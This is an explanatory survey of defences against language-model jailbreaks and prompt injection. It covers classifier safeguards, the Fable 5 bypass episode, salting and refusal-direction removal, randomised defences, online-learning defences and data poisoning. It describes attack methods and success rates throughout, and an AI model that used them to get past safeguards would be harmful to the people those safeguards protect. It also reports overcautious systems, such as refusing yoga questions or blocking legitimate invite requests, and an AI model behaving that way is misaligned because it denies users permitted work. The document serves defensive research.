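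Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. About 183 actively took part and spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more. None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten test questions with even half the detail an unprotected model gives. But the prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on claude.ai, which was too much for a usable product.

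Sharma and colleagues then trained smaller classifiers on a longer list of permitted content. These cut the success rate of prepared attacks about chemical weapons from 86% to under 5%. They refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary conversations and increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%. However, the 3,000 hours of human attacks did not test this version, so nobody had shown that one system could combine the prototype's robustness with the low refusal rate.

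*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds of attack that broke the 2025 design in later testing. Some attackers scattered pieces of a harmful request through harmless text. Others had the model answer in coded language that looked innocent without the question. The reply classifier checked only the reply, so it could miss the connection to the question. The attacks also made the model less capable. Claude Opus 4's accuracy on difficult science questions fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one attack and to 49% with another.

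The researchers responded with a classifier that checks the reply together with the prompt. This cost 50% more to run, so they added a cheaper check in front of it. In the final design, that check is a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of the protected model's own activations. The model has to compute those anyway, so the probe costs almost nothing. It sent about 5.5% of traffic on to the full classifier, and the system then used a combined score:

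final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score.

The table compares the systems. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of eight test questions.

| System | Computing cost, relative to the older design | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Ordinary requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
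| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The reduction in compute is large and clear, but the gain in robustness over the older design is less certain, because one vulnerability is too few to estimate a rate. If the final system had been as weak as the older one, testers would have found an average of 3.7 vulnerabilities in 198,000 attempts, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The size of the fall in refusals depends on the baseline. Cunningham and colleagues compare their 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% from 2025, but their own version of the older design had a rate of only 0.073%.

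Nobody found a universal jailbreak for the final system in 1,736 hours of testing. The bounty programme had not found one for the third system in the table either, but outside experts did, using automated tools and considerable effort.

A low false positive rate can still affect many people. An operator with 200,000 harmless requests a day would block about 100 of them at a rate of 0.05%, and 760 at 0.38%. The rate can be much higher for requests about the subject the classifier covers, so a chemistry school should test the classifier on its own traffic before relying on an average.

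### The Claude Fable 5 patch

In June 2026 a single bypass led to the suspension of Fable 5, a commercial model that Anthropic had released on June 9. On June 12 the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

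The government acted after learning of a report by Amazon researchers. According to Tech Times' *Amazon Triggered Claude Fable 5 Shutdown* (2026), which cites the *Wall Street Journal*, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, alerted Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick then issued a directive. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and hosts its models.

According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the researchers got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* describes the method as essentially asking the model to read a specific codebase and fix any flaws.

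Anthropic argued that the bypass was narrow and gave attackers nothing new. In its tests, weaker models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, could find the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tested on the exploit could reproduce it, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. As a safety margin, Anthropic had set Fable 5's classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless. In its view, the bypass let through requests in this margin but did not give access to the dangerous abilities that the classifiers are meant to block.

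The directive cited national security, but Anthropic says the letter did not explain the specific concern. Lawrence (2026), in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, reports that a senior official later blamed the company's "recklessness" in addressing vulnerabilities, which had damaged the government's trust. Anthropic's tests address how harmful the known outputs were, but the official objected to how the company had responded. The tests also don't show whether someone could have developed the bypass into something more dangerous.

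Anthropic trained a new classifier on the behaviour in Amazon's report, and says it blocks that technique in over 99% of cases. Researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, found both extraordinarily strong. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

The new classifier also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic did not publish how many more, so operators cannot compare the new rate with the launch figure of under 5% of sessions. Affected users still get an answer, but it comes from the fallback model, Opus 4.8, which is less capable.

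Some extra false positives were probably unavoidable, because a programmer who wants to fix a flaw and an attacker who wants to exploit it can send the same code with the same question. A critic of the controls, quoted by Willison (2026) on a programming blog, argued that the prompts worked because they were defensive requests, and that removing the model's ability to answer them would make it worse at fixing bugs.

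Developers can also loosen a classifier. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes an August update that cut biology requests sent to the weaker model by about 85%. Operators who depend on such a model should therefore repeat both the attack tests and the harmless-traffic tests after each update.

### What one patch shows about the next attack

The 99% figure applies to the technique in Amazon's report. It is most like Peng and colleagues' result for strategies their classifier had already trained on, where retraining worked best. Anthropic's announcement gives no figure for altered versions of the technique or for a new search against the patched system.

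*One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* (Hall, 2026) reports that the bug-bounty company 0DIN found that 11 known jailbreaks worked on Fable 5 on its first day. The suspension cut the testing short, so there may have been more. 0DIN had counted 91 on Opus 4.8 and 130 on Opus 4.7, which suggests that the new model and its safeguards already stopped far more attacks than a patch for one technique could. These counts do not measure how harmful each jailbreak was. FAR.AI's tests in July found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5. *Fable 5 Hacked Again After 48 Hours* (Red Hot Cyber, 2026) repeats a researcher's claim of a new bypass two days after the model returned, but calls it an online rumour.

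How much a patch slows the next attacker depends on how many other techniques it stops. Suppose an attacker has 500 known jailbreaks, 11 of which work, and tries them in random order. The first success comes after 42 attempts on average. That rises to 46 if a patch stops only one of the 11, and to 84 if the defender's variants are broad enough for the patch to stop six.

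## Making each deployment different

Retraining gives every copy of a model the same new weights, so a prompt that works on one copy works on all of them. A defender can also make the copies differ, so that a prompt found on one may fail on others and the attacker gets fewer uses out of each search. Websites have long protected stored passwords in a similar way, by adding a different random value to each password before hashing it.

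A website normally stores a hash of each password, a scrambled value that is easy to compute from the password but very hard to reverse. A thief who steals the hashes can still guess passwords, hash the guesses and look for matches. If many sites use the same hash function, someone can hash millions of likely passwords once and share the results. A rainbow table stores such results compactly.

To prevent this, the site adds a different random string, called a salt, to each user's password before hashing it. Suppose a thief has 1,000 stolen hashes and a list of 10 million likely passwords. Without salts, the thief can check the list against all 1,000 hashes with 10 million hash computations, or skip those computations by using a ready-made table. With salts, the thief has to hash the whole list again for each user, which takes 10 billion computations. Attacking one particular user still takes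 only 10 million. The salt does not have to be secret, and sites usually store it next to the hash.

*Locking it down*, by Vörös of the security company Sophos, applied this idea to language models in October 2025. Vörös observes that many organisations deploy the same few models with little customisation, so attackers can prepare jailbreaks once and reuse them like a rainbow table. Sophos's method, LLM salting, retrains a copy of the model so that it still refuses harmful requests but its internal activity when refusing is different.

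### The refusal direction

The activations at one layer of a model, for one token, are a list of several thousand numbers, which can be treated as a point in space. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, compared these points for harmful and harmless instructions in 13 open-weight chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. They calculated

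r = mean activation on harmful prompts − mean activation on harmless prompts.

The result, r, is the refusal direction. The researchers calculated a candidate at every layer for each token after the user's instruction, and kept the one that controlled refusals best.

Removing the part of every activation that lies along r largely stopped the models from refusing harmful requests. Adding r to the activations for harmless requests made the models refuse those too. One model declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

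Arditi and colleagues also found that nonsense suffixes suppress the refusal direction. A gradient search fits such a suffix to one model's activations, so moving that direction might make the suffix useless.

### Sophos's experiment

Salting adds a penalty to the ordinary training loss. In outline,

loss = cross-entropy + penalty for alignment with r on harmful prompts.

Cross-entropy is low when the model gives a high probability to the replies in its training data, which include refusals of harmful requests. The penalty depends on the cosine similarity between an activation h and the refusal direction:

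cos(h, r) = (h · r) ÷ (‖h‖ × ‖r‖).

The cosine similarity between h and r is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles, and −1 when they are opposite. Vörös applied the penalty at layers 16 to 20, where activations during refusals were most closely aligned with r. The two terms train the model to keep refusing, but with activations that point in a different direction from r.

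The experiment used two small open-weight models from 2023, Llama-2-7B and Vicuna-7B. For each, Vörös took 300 attacks made with the 2023 gradient method, all of which worked on the original model, and tried them on a salted version. Only 2.75% still worked on salted Llama, and 1.35% on salted Vicuna. On Llama, roughly 40% to 60% of the attacks still worked after ordinary fine-tuning on the same data without the penalty, and the same was true after changing the system prompt.

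Operators should therefore not expect fine-tuning a public model to protect it from attacks prepared on the original. Vörös found that the refusal direction hardly changed during ordinary fine-tuning. Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *One Leak Away*, also found that adversarial prompts optimised on a public model transferred best to private models fine-tuned from it, even though the attacker had no access to the private models.

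Salting did not noticeably change scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Llama scored 46.8% and Vicuna scored 49.2%. But MMLU does not measure whether a model refuses more harmless requests, which training on refusals can cause.

About eight of the 300 attacks (2.75%) still work on salted Llama, and an attacker needs only one. An attacker who tried them in random order would need about 33 attempts on average to reach the first success, which would cost 67 cents at $0.02 an attempt. On Vicuna, where about four still work, it would take 60 attempts and cost $1.20. However, if each suffix was fitted to a single harmful request, the prompts that still work may not include one for the request this attacker cares about.

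### How far the password analogy holds

Sophos' *Getting salty with LLMs*, a preview of the research, states that salting forces attackers to recompute their attacks for each salted copy. A password salt also forces attackers to recompute, without making any single computation harder. Similarly, a new search for attacks on a salted model could be as easy as the search on the original. The experiment did not test this because Vörös prepared all 300 attacks before the salting.

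Salting prevents attackers from computing gradients on the exact model they want to attack, as long as the salted weights stay private. Attackers then have to search using only the model's replies, or practise on a similar model.

Salting also changes a model much less than it changes a password's hash. The salted hash is unrelated to the original, but a salted model keeps most of the original's knowledge and habits. An attacker could therefore start a new search from the eight surviving prompts, or from failed ones that came close. Nobody has measured how much time this would save, but Yin and colleagues' experiments showed that practice on one model can make an attack on another possible.

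Vörös's explanation of the result points to another shortcut for attackers. On the original model, the suffixes made the activations for harmful requests look more like those for harmless ones. Vörös suggests that salting roughly reverses the refusal direction, so the same suffixes now strengthen the refusal. If so, an attacker who has read about the method could salt a copy of the public model and search for adversarial prompts on that copy.

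Such prompts might work on many salted deployments, because the penalty contains no random element. A website salts each user's password with a different random value, but Sophos's penalty pushes every copy of a model away from the same r, so two copies trained this way could end up much alike. Vörös compared the original model with a salted version but did not test whether attacks found on one salted copy work on another, which an operator with many deployments would need to know.

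Even truly different copies would protect against some attackers more than others. A prompt injection has to work on the victim's copy. If each customer has a different copy, an attacker who tests an injection on their own account learns less about how it will work on the victim's. But someone who wants harmful information can use any copy that provides it. If an old jailbreak had an independent 1% chance of working on each of 500 salted copies, it would have about a 99% chance of working on at least one.

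The evidence for salting is thus limited to two small, old models and one kind of attack, and it doesn't include attackers who adapted to the defence. Vörös suggests testing larger models and other attacks, including TAP, in which a second language model rewrites the prompt. No independent replication seems to have appeared by December 2026.

### AnchorRep and fresh attacks

The closest later experiment is *AnchorRep* (Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues, 2026). Its defence also moves a model's activations on harmful prompts, but away from those of a different model, called the anchor. It measures the two models' similarity by comparing which prompts each one represents as alike. An adapter learns to reduce this similarity on harmful prompts, while other loss terms encourage refusals and keep replies to ordinary requests close to the original model's.

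The researchers sent each defended model 2,000 suffix attacks prepared on 20 models. They also ran new gradient searches on the defended weights for 100 harmful requests per model. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded.

| Model | Prepared attacks, before | Prepared attacks, after | New search, before | New search, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 36.0 | 1.1 | 76 | 40 |
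| Vicuna-7B | 2.9 | 0.0 | 86 | 54 |
| Phi-3-medium | 1.3 | 0.0 | 54 | 42 |
| Qwen-1.5-14B | 1.1 | 1.0 | 42 | 10 |
| Llama-3-8B | 1.5 | 0.4 | 2 | 2 |

The defence helped greatly against the prepared attacks only on Mistral, because those attacks rarely worked on the other models even without it. The paper's main results give slightly different figures after the defence for Llama-3 (1.1%) and Qwen (0.4%), but the conclusion is the same.

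The new searches show that a defence can block old prompts and still be vulnerable to new ones. The prepared set seems to have included 100 attacks optimised on each model before the defence was applied, so that part of the test was very similar to Sophos's. On Mistral, two of those 100 still worked, while a new search succeeded for 40 requests out of 100. The defence did make new searches harder on four of the five models, so it did more than a password salt would. But an attacker with the weights could still often break Mistral, Vicuna and Phi-3.

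Attackers who work in ordinary language do not need the weights. PAIR, which improves a prompt by reading the model's replies, succeeded for 76% of requests on Mistral without the defence and 66% with it. TAP's success rate stayed at 58%. On Llama-3, the defence reduced PAIR's success rate from 50% to zero, but TAP's only from 50% to 42%.

The side effects also varied. On harmless questions that sound dangerous, the change in refusals ranged from a drop of 7.7 percentage points on Llama-3 to a rise of 6.2 points on Qwen. On a second test of this kind, Vicuna refused 12.8 points more often. The strength of the push away from the anchor must be tuned separately for each model. When the researchers made it too weak on Mistral, refusals of the dangerous-sounding questions rose by 76 points.

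Training took 15 to 30 minutes on one graphics processor. At half an hour per copy, salting 500 deployments would take 250 hours of computing, which is affordable. Testing 500 slightly different models would probably cost more, and the operator would have to repeat both whenever the developer released a new version.

Wertheizer and colleagues retrained each model several times with different harmful prompts, and at most 5% of the prepared attacks succeeded against any version. But as with salting, they did not test whether attacks found on one retrained copy worked on another.

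Giving each copy a random difference might reduce the risk from reused prompts. *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases* (August 2026) introduces a method that edits the weights to replace the activations that cause refusals with random substitutes. It is meant to stop people who have the weights from finding and deleting the refusal direction, so its value against reused prompts is unknown.

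### Differences between deployments and between requests

A salted copy stays the same until the operator retrains it, so an attacker can study it. A moving-target defence keeps changing part of the system, sometimes with every request, so that what an attacker learns goes out of date.

One drawback of frequent changes is that an attacker can succeed by resending the same prompt. Suppose a defence has ten possible configurations and the prompt works on only one of them. If each deployment keeps one configuration, the prompt fails on nine deployments in ten, however often the attacker resends it. If every deployment picks a configuration at random for each request, each attempt has a 10% chance of working on any deployment, and seven attempts give the attacker a better than even chance of succeeding at least once.

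| What varies | What is hidden | What querying reveals | Whether retries defeat it | Cost in quality and upkeep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, by salting | How this copy's activations differ | Which prompts work on this copy | Resending rarely helps, but a new search may | Retraining and retesting every copy |
| System prompt | The operator's wording | Often the wording itself | Resending helps little, but rewording may | Cheap to run, but each version needs testing |
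| Separators around user text | The markers in the next request | Only markers that have expired | Yes, if the attack does not depend on them | Very little |
| Characters in the input | Which characters will change | How often a prompt survives the changes | Yes, quickly if the prompt is sturdy | Several model runs per request, and more misunderstandings |
| Decoding settings | The settings for the next reply | How often a prompt works | Yes, because each retry gets new settings | Less consistent replies, and some APIs do not allow it |
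| The model itself | Which model will answer | Often which models are in use | Yes, once a weak model answers | Separate testing for each model |

### Private system prompts and changing separators

Operators can easily write different system prompts for different deployments, but simple queries can often extract them. The system prompt also matters much more for some models than for others. Arditi and colleagues edited the refusal direction out of several models' weights and tested them with and without their default system prompts. Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers 22.6% of the time with its system prompt and 79.9% without it. Qwen-7B gave them 79.2% of the time with its prompt and 74.8% without it, so its prompt gave no protection.

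An operator can change the markers that separate the instructions from the user's text, rather than the instructions themselves. *To Protect the LLM Agent Against the Prompt Injection Attack* (2025) warns that an attacker can send varied inputs to an agent and gradually infer how it assembles its prompts. The proposed defence, Polymorphic Prompt Assembling, picks a pair of markers at random for each request. Its pool had only 84 pairs, so a pair leaked in one reply would eventually be used again.

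In *Strengthening Polymorphic Prompt Assembling*, Dorzhiev and Liu (2026) use the time, a session identifier and a random number to generate a new pair of markers for every request. The model still repeated the markers every time an attack asked for them, but by then they were useless to the attacker. Generating them took almost no time, and the quality of replies to 100 harmless requests did not fall.

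They tested both versions with fixed injections. One injection disguised its instructions by replacing letters with numbers and claimed to be urgent. On Llama-3.3-70B, it succeeded 88% of the time against the old pool and 38% against the new markers. On DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the rates were 45% and 38%, a difference that could be due to chance.

The new markers have a different format from the old ones, which may explain the improvement on Llama by making the boundary clearer to the model. Secrecy is probably not the cause, because the injection was a fixed text that did not use the markers, and no markers leaked in that test. An attacker can still easily retry the injection. If attempts are independent, a 38% chance of success per attempt gives a 76% chance of at least one success in three attempts.

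### Random changes to the input

Suffixes from gradient searches are fragile, and changing a few characters often breaks them. Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothLLM*, turned this into a defence with four steps:

1. Make several copies of the user's prompt.
2. Replace, insert or scramble a small percentage of the characters in each copy at random.
3. Run the model on every copy and check which replies are harmful.
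4. Return a reply that agrees with the majority.

With more than six copies and random replacements, the success rate of the 2023 gradient attack fell from 98% on Vicuna and about half on Llama 2 to under 1% on both. Two copies reduced it to 13.9% on Vicuna and 3.1% on Llama 2. Prompts in ordinary language were harder to stop, presumably because a model can understand a sentence with a few misspellings. PAIR's success rate fell by a factor of 29 on GPT-3.5 but only by half on Vicuna and GPT-4.

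The vote widens the difference between fragile and sturdy prompts. Suppose the defence makes ten copies of a prompt, each copy has the same independent chance of producing a harmful reply, and the attack succeeds if at least six do.

| Chance that an altered copy still works | Chance that the attack wins the vote | Attempts for even odds |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.6% | 109 |
| 40% | 17% | 4 |
| 60% | 63% | 1 |
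| 80% | 97% | 1 |

An attacker whose prompt fails under most random changes can resend it until one set of changes leaves it working, but this takes many attempts. Searching for a prompt that works despite most changes would be more effective. An attacker who knows how the changes are made can randomly alter each candidate many times, test the results on a private copy of the model, and keep the candidates that still work most often. The attacker can easily measure the average effect of the changes without being able to predict them for any one request.

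Robey and colleagues did try an adaptive attack, optimising suffixes against a simplified version of the defence through which gradients can be computed. These suffixes did no better than ones made for the undefended model. This is better evidence than a test on old attacks alone, but it covers only one search method, and the defence's own developers designed the test. It also doesn't cover attacks in ordinary language, which were already harder to defend against.

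Ten copies of a prompt need ten model runs instead of the usual one. Accuracy can also drop. With 20 copies and 5% of characters changed, scores on a test of everyday physical reasoning fell from 76.7% to 70.3% on Llama 2 and from 77.4% to 71.9% on Vicuna. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) argues that character changes can make ordinary requests unintelligible, and proposes changes that preserve the requests' meaning.

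Robey and colleagues also describe a variant meant to preserve quality. The model answers the original prompt unless every altered copy produced a harmful reply. They report that this restored the model's performance on a test of following instructions and gave similar protection against the gradient attack and PAIR. That protection is hard to explain from the rule as printed, because a fragile suffix fails on most of the altered copies, and the model would then answer the original prompt with the suffix intact. An operator should test the variant before relying on it, and would still need the extra runs.

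### Changing the decoding settings

Temperature and the other sampling settings affect how often an attack works. In *FlexLLM*, Chen, Guo and Yan (2024) proposed drawing these settings at random for each request from almost 4,000 combinations. Their defence also picks from a pool of system prompts that ChatGPT reworded and that resisted attacks in earlier tests. It needs no access to the model's weights, so an operator who rents a model could in principle use it.

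The researchers tested it on five small models with prompts prepared in advance. Three of the models already resisted nearly all of these prompts. On Dolphin, a version of Llama 2 without safety training, the average success rate of four attacks fell from 33% to 15%, and on Vicuna it fell from 9% to 3%.

Random settings alone do not seem to explain the improvement. In a separate comparison on Dolphin, attacks succeeded about half the time whether the settings changed for each request or stayed fixed. With the full defence, which used selected settings and system prompts, 15% succeeded. The selection method is also doubtful, because the algorithm printed in the paper makes settings that led to refusals less likely to be used again, which is the opposite of what a defender wants. The reworded system prompts are therefore the most likely source of the improvement.

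The test assumed that the attacker had no access to the target, so it did not include retries. Settings that change between attempts help an attacker who can resend a prompt, because each attempt is a new chance to get settings under which the prompt works. Random settings can also make the model's replies to honest users less consistent, particularly at high temperatures. Many operators can no longer change these settings.

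### Rotating among models

Using a different model changes a deployment more than adjusting the model's settings does. An operator could send each request to one of several companies' models, which have different weights and training. A prompt fitted to one model would fail whenever the request went to another.

If an operator rotates among several models, an attacker can keep trying until the weakest one answers. Suppose there are four models, and a prompt works 20% of the time on one of them and never on the other three. Each attempt has a 5% chance of success, so 14 attempts give better than even odds. The operator would have been safer using any of the other three models for every request. Keeping the list of models secret would not help much, because tools such as LLMmap can identify a model from a few replies.

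*Jailbreaker in Jail* (Chen, Paliwal and Yan, 2023) describes a system that avoids this problem by looking for an answer consistent with those of several chatbots and filtering out unsafe or unhelpful replies. On 2023 chatbots, it reduced the attack success rate from 37.5% to zero and the refusal rate from 50% to zero. The filter and the comparison may have contributed more than the rotation did, and the result is weak evidence that the system would stop attackers who adapt to it.

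If a reply goes out only when several models agree that the request is acceptable, an attacker needs one prompt that works on all of them. The difficulty depends on the models. In FAR.AI's tests, many of the same templates worked on both Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so requiring those two to agree would probably have left usable attacks. Adding one of the models that resisted every template would have helped far more. Requiring agreement also means that the operator must pay for several models on every request, retest the combination whenever one changes, and accept more false positives, since any one model can block a harmless request. An operator who can afford only one model per request should probably use the most robust one every time.

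## Learning from attacks and limiting attempts

Salting and random changes make a prepared prompt less likely to work, but they do not adapt to what an attacker has just tried. An operator can also change the system as attacks arrive, without waiting until the model is next retrained and redeployed. The operator can store what it learns from each attack in the model's context, in trained weights, or in the service's records of accounts and requests.

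| Where the lesson goes | What the operator stores | What it changes | How to undo it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context | Past attacks, or rules based on them | Later conversations that include the stored text | Delete the text | Limited space, and broad rules cause refusals |
| Weights | An updated adapter or a small helper model | Every later request that uses it | Reload an earlier copy | Bad lessons are hard to find and remove |
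| Service's records | Counts, flags and links between accounts | How many more attempts an attacker gets | Lift the limit or ban | New accounts and offline search |

### A prompt rewriter that learns during an attack

*Online Learning Defense against Iterative Jailbreak Attacks via Prompt Optimization* (Kaneko, Talat and Baldwin, 2025) describes a defense in which a small model rewrites every prompt before it reaches the main model. Jailbreaks are often long and obscure, so the rewriter first learns to turn them back into the plain harmful requests they disguise. Reinforcement learning then rewards it when the main model refuses harmful prompts and gives good answers to harmless ones. Since the rewriter is separate, even an operator who rents the main model could use it.

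The rewriter keeps learning while in use. Software checks each reply for any of 208 phrases typical of refusals. If it finds one, it treats the prompt as an attack and trains the rewriter so that such prompts are refused more reliably. It updates the rewriter every five prompts and includes some of the original training examples so that the rewriter does not forget them.

An attacker who sends many versions of one prompt could push the rewriter too far in a single direction. To prevent this, the method splits each gradient into a part that points the same way as recent updates and a part that doesn't, and shrinks the first:

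update = 0.01 × (part along recent updates) + (remaining part).

Without this step, attacks on Llama 3 succeeded about 11 percentage points more often.

The researchers tested five attacks that improve a prompt over many rounds. For each test, they left the attack being tested out of the rewriter's initial training. The table shows the attacks' success rates on Llama 3, as judged by a safeguard classifier.

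| Attack | No defence | Rewriter, no online learning | Rewriter with online learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| I-GCG (gradient search) | 92% | 56% | 30% |
| AutoDAN (evolutionary search) | 91% | 51% | 33% |
| PAIR (rewriting by a language model) | 98% | 61% | 31% |
| TAP (branching rewrites) | 91% | 45% | 32% |
| LLMStinger (reinforcement learning) | 99% | 62% | 36% |

Online learning also reduced attack success rates from 48–58% to 32–38% on OLMo 2, and from 40–47% to 23–33% on GPT-4o mini. I-GCG could not run on GPT-4o mini because it needs gradients. These reductions are large, but they were measured on older models, and about a third of the attacks still worked.

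The training signal is a weakness because the software identifies attacks by looking for refusal phrases in the main model's replies. A successful jailbreak gets a helpful reply with no such phrase, so the rewriter learns nothing from it. If the main model wrongly refuses a harmless prompt, the software treats that prompt as an attack and trains the rewriter to repeat the mistake. The tests could have missed this problem, because they measured the quality of replies to harmless prompts by perplexity (how unlikely the model finds a good reference answer) and did not count refusals. Perplexity on Llama 3 was 7.4 without a defence, 6.8 with the fixed rewriter and 7.0 with online learning (lower is better). None of the five attacks tried to exploit the learning itself.

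### CLaaS, from live conversation to new adapter

Fallah, Naihin and colleagues (2026), in *CLaaS*, describe a system that retrains part of the main model during use. The name stands for "continual learning as a service". It works in five steps:

1. An application sends its conversations to the model through an ordinary chat API.
2. A verifier scores each reply, giving 1 if it followed the operator's rules and 0 if it broke any.
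3. The conversation and score go into a buffer, which holds up to 512 examples.
4. Once the buffer has at least 32 examples, a training program draws 32 at random and uses them to update a small adapter. The model continues to answer requests in the meantime.
5. The server loads the new adapter, and later conversations use it.

An update takes 5 to 10 seconds. In the experiment, a conversation with an attacker took 30 to 60 seconds, so training easily kept up.

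The researchers used Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, and 100 scenarios in which a system prompt sets several rules, such as keeping a codeword secret and writing in formal English. An attacking model had up to three messages per scenario to make Qwen break a rule. After each message, the attacker received Qwen's reply and the verifier's verdict. Qwen learned from the scenarios in five groups of 20, and the researchers saved a copy of the adapter after each group.

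They compared three ways of training the adapter. PPO and REINFORCE++ are reinforcement learning methods that use only the score. Self-distillation also uses written feedback. A slowly changing copy of the model receives the conversation and the feedback, and training moves the working model's token probabilities towards the copy's. For comparison, they also tested Qwen without further training, keeping past attacks and the verifier's feedback in its context.

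| Method | Final compliance, all scenarios | Compliance on groups not yet used | Forgetting, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| No learning | 27.2% | – | – |
| Examples in context | 24.1% | 28.3% | 8.9 |
| REINFORCE++ | 43.9% | 37.0% | 8.3 |
| PPO | 49.0% | 37.6% | 5.4 |
| Self-distillation | 75.2% | 61.2% | 4.2 |

Self-distillation raised compliance from 27.2% to 75.2%, while examples in the context did not help. The 75.2% is for scenarios that Qwen had already trained on. The average over the groups that each saved adapter had not yet seen was 61.2%, which is more relevant to an operator who expects new rules and new attacks.

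The last column measures how much the model got worse at earlier scenarios:

forgetting = average over earlier groups of (best score at any saved copy − final score).

A loss of 4.2 points is small compared with the overall gain, but some attacks the model had learned to resist evidently worked again.

Using each example for several updates makes learning faster, but old examples reflect the behavior of an earlier version of the model. With self-distillation, final compliance rose from 45.3% when examples stayed in the buffer for one update to 75.2% when they stayed for up to 50. REINFORCE++ did best with a limit of 25 updates and collapsed at 50. An operator should therefore test each new adapter before deploying it to users, which the published CLaaS loop does not do.

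CLaaS also depends on a reliable verifier. Each scenario in the experiment had a short program that could check its rules exactly. A program can check whether a reply contains a codeword, but not whether an explanation of chemistry is dangerous. To judge that, an operator would need people or another language model, and training would teach the adapter to repeat their mistakes. A verifier that checks only for broken rules can also reward a useless reply. Fallah and colleagues did not report how the trained model treated honest users.

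### Written rules in the context

Other researchers have had much better results by putting lessons from attacks in the model's context. *Self-Evolving Defense* (Le, Gondi and colleagues, 2026) presents a system called SED that learns from attacks without changing any weights. After each task, a judging model reads the transcript. If the agent did something harmful, a language model writes a general rule about what to look for and how to respond, and SED groups related rules under broader ones. Before the next task, SED finds the three most relevant rules and adds them to the system prompt, along with the broader rules above them.

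The researchers built up the memory in stages on DeepSeek-V4-Flash and tested it against two attacks that adapt to the target's replies.

| What the context contains | AutoDAN-Turbo's success rate per goal | X-Teaming's success rate per goal |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 98.0% | 50.0% |
| Stored examples of successful attacks | 42.3% | 19.7% |
| Separate rules | 28.1% | 14.0% |
| Rules grouped under broader ones | 17.8% | 7.8% |

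Even stored examples helped here, unlike in the CLaaS experiment. CLaaS kept every example until the context reached 20,000 tokens and then dropped the oldest, while SED looked for relevant ones. The models and tasks also differed, so it is unclear how much of the difference in results comes from how the examples were selected. Lessons in the context can evidently help, but an operator shouldn't expect a long list of old attacks to protect a small model.

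SED learns from attacks that succeed, so the first few get through. AutoDAN-Turbo achieved ten of 100 harmful goals in one run, including the earliest ones, when SED's memory was still empty.

### How attackers can teach bad lessons

If a system learns from its users, attackers can poison it by deliberately sending it misleading examples. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) simulated an ordinary user who could only write prompts and vote on replies. The user got the model to produce a false statement some of the time and upvoted it whenever it appeared. When such votes made up 200 of 2,000 training examples, a small model's rate of choosing a false claim about an invented animal in a multiple-choice test rose from 5% to as much as 65%.

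Honest votes did not dilute the effect much. In a test with false financial news, mixing 100 poisoned examples with 10,000 honest ones raised how often the model chose the false answer from 34% to 73%. A busy service therefore cannot rely on its volume of honest feedback for protection.

Poisoning was less effective when the model answered freely. Even with 5,000 poisoned examples out of 10,000, it gave the false answer only 16% of the time. But 200 poisoned examples were enough to make it use an insecure way of writing code in 60% of its free answers.

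The same kind of feedback could weaken a model's refusals, although these experiments did not try to do that. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) includes a real chat log in which a user gave positive feedback to jailbroken replies. A model trained on that feedback would learn that those replies were good answers.

Attackers can also corrupt classifiers that learn from collected attacks. In *Rapid Poison*, 18 corrupted jailbreaks made up about 1% of a classifier's retraining data. Depending on the attacker's aim, the retrained classifier blocked up to 100% of one kind of harmless request, or missed up to 96% of harmful requests that had a feature the attacker chose.

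The researchers also tested two protections. The first, a language model that screened incoming jailbreaks, caught about 90% of the corrupted ones and wrongly rejected 3.8% of the clean ones. The second, generating the training variants with Meta SecAlign, reduced false positives on legal questions from 98% to zero in one test. But that test used fixed injections, and Meta SecAlign is much weaker against adaptive ones.

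People can check examples before training. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a safeguard classifier that the security company Sangfor has been updating from live traffic since April 2026. Staff spend about two hours confirming each new threat and preparing examples, and software does most of the remaining work. The researchers keep the human step partly because it makes the system hard to poison, though they did not test it against a deliberate poisoning attempt.

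### Rules that lead to growing refusals

A system can also learn too broad a rule from an attack. In *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents*, Noor and Jiang (2026) tested this on SED with an agent that manages a workplace chat. They hid an instruction to add an outsider to a private channel, and the agent obeyed. SED correctly classified this as harmful, but often wrote rules that treated membership changes in general as suspicious.

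After this one attack, the agent completed only 18 of 50 legitimate requests to add or invite people, down from all 50 before. It still completed all unrelated tasks and blocked all 60 further injections. An operator who watched only the attack success rate would not have noticed that the agent was failing legitimate requests.

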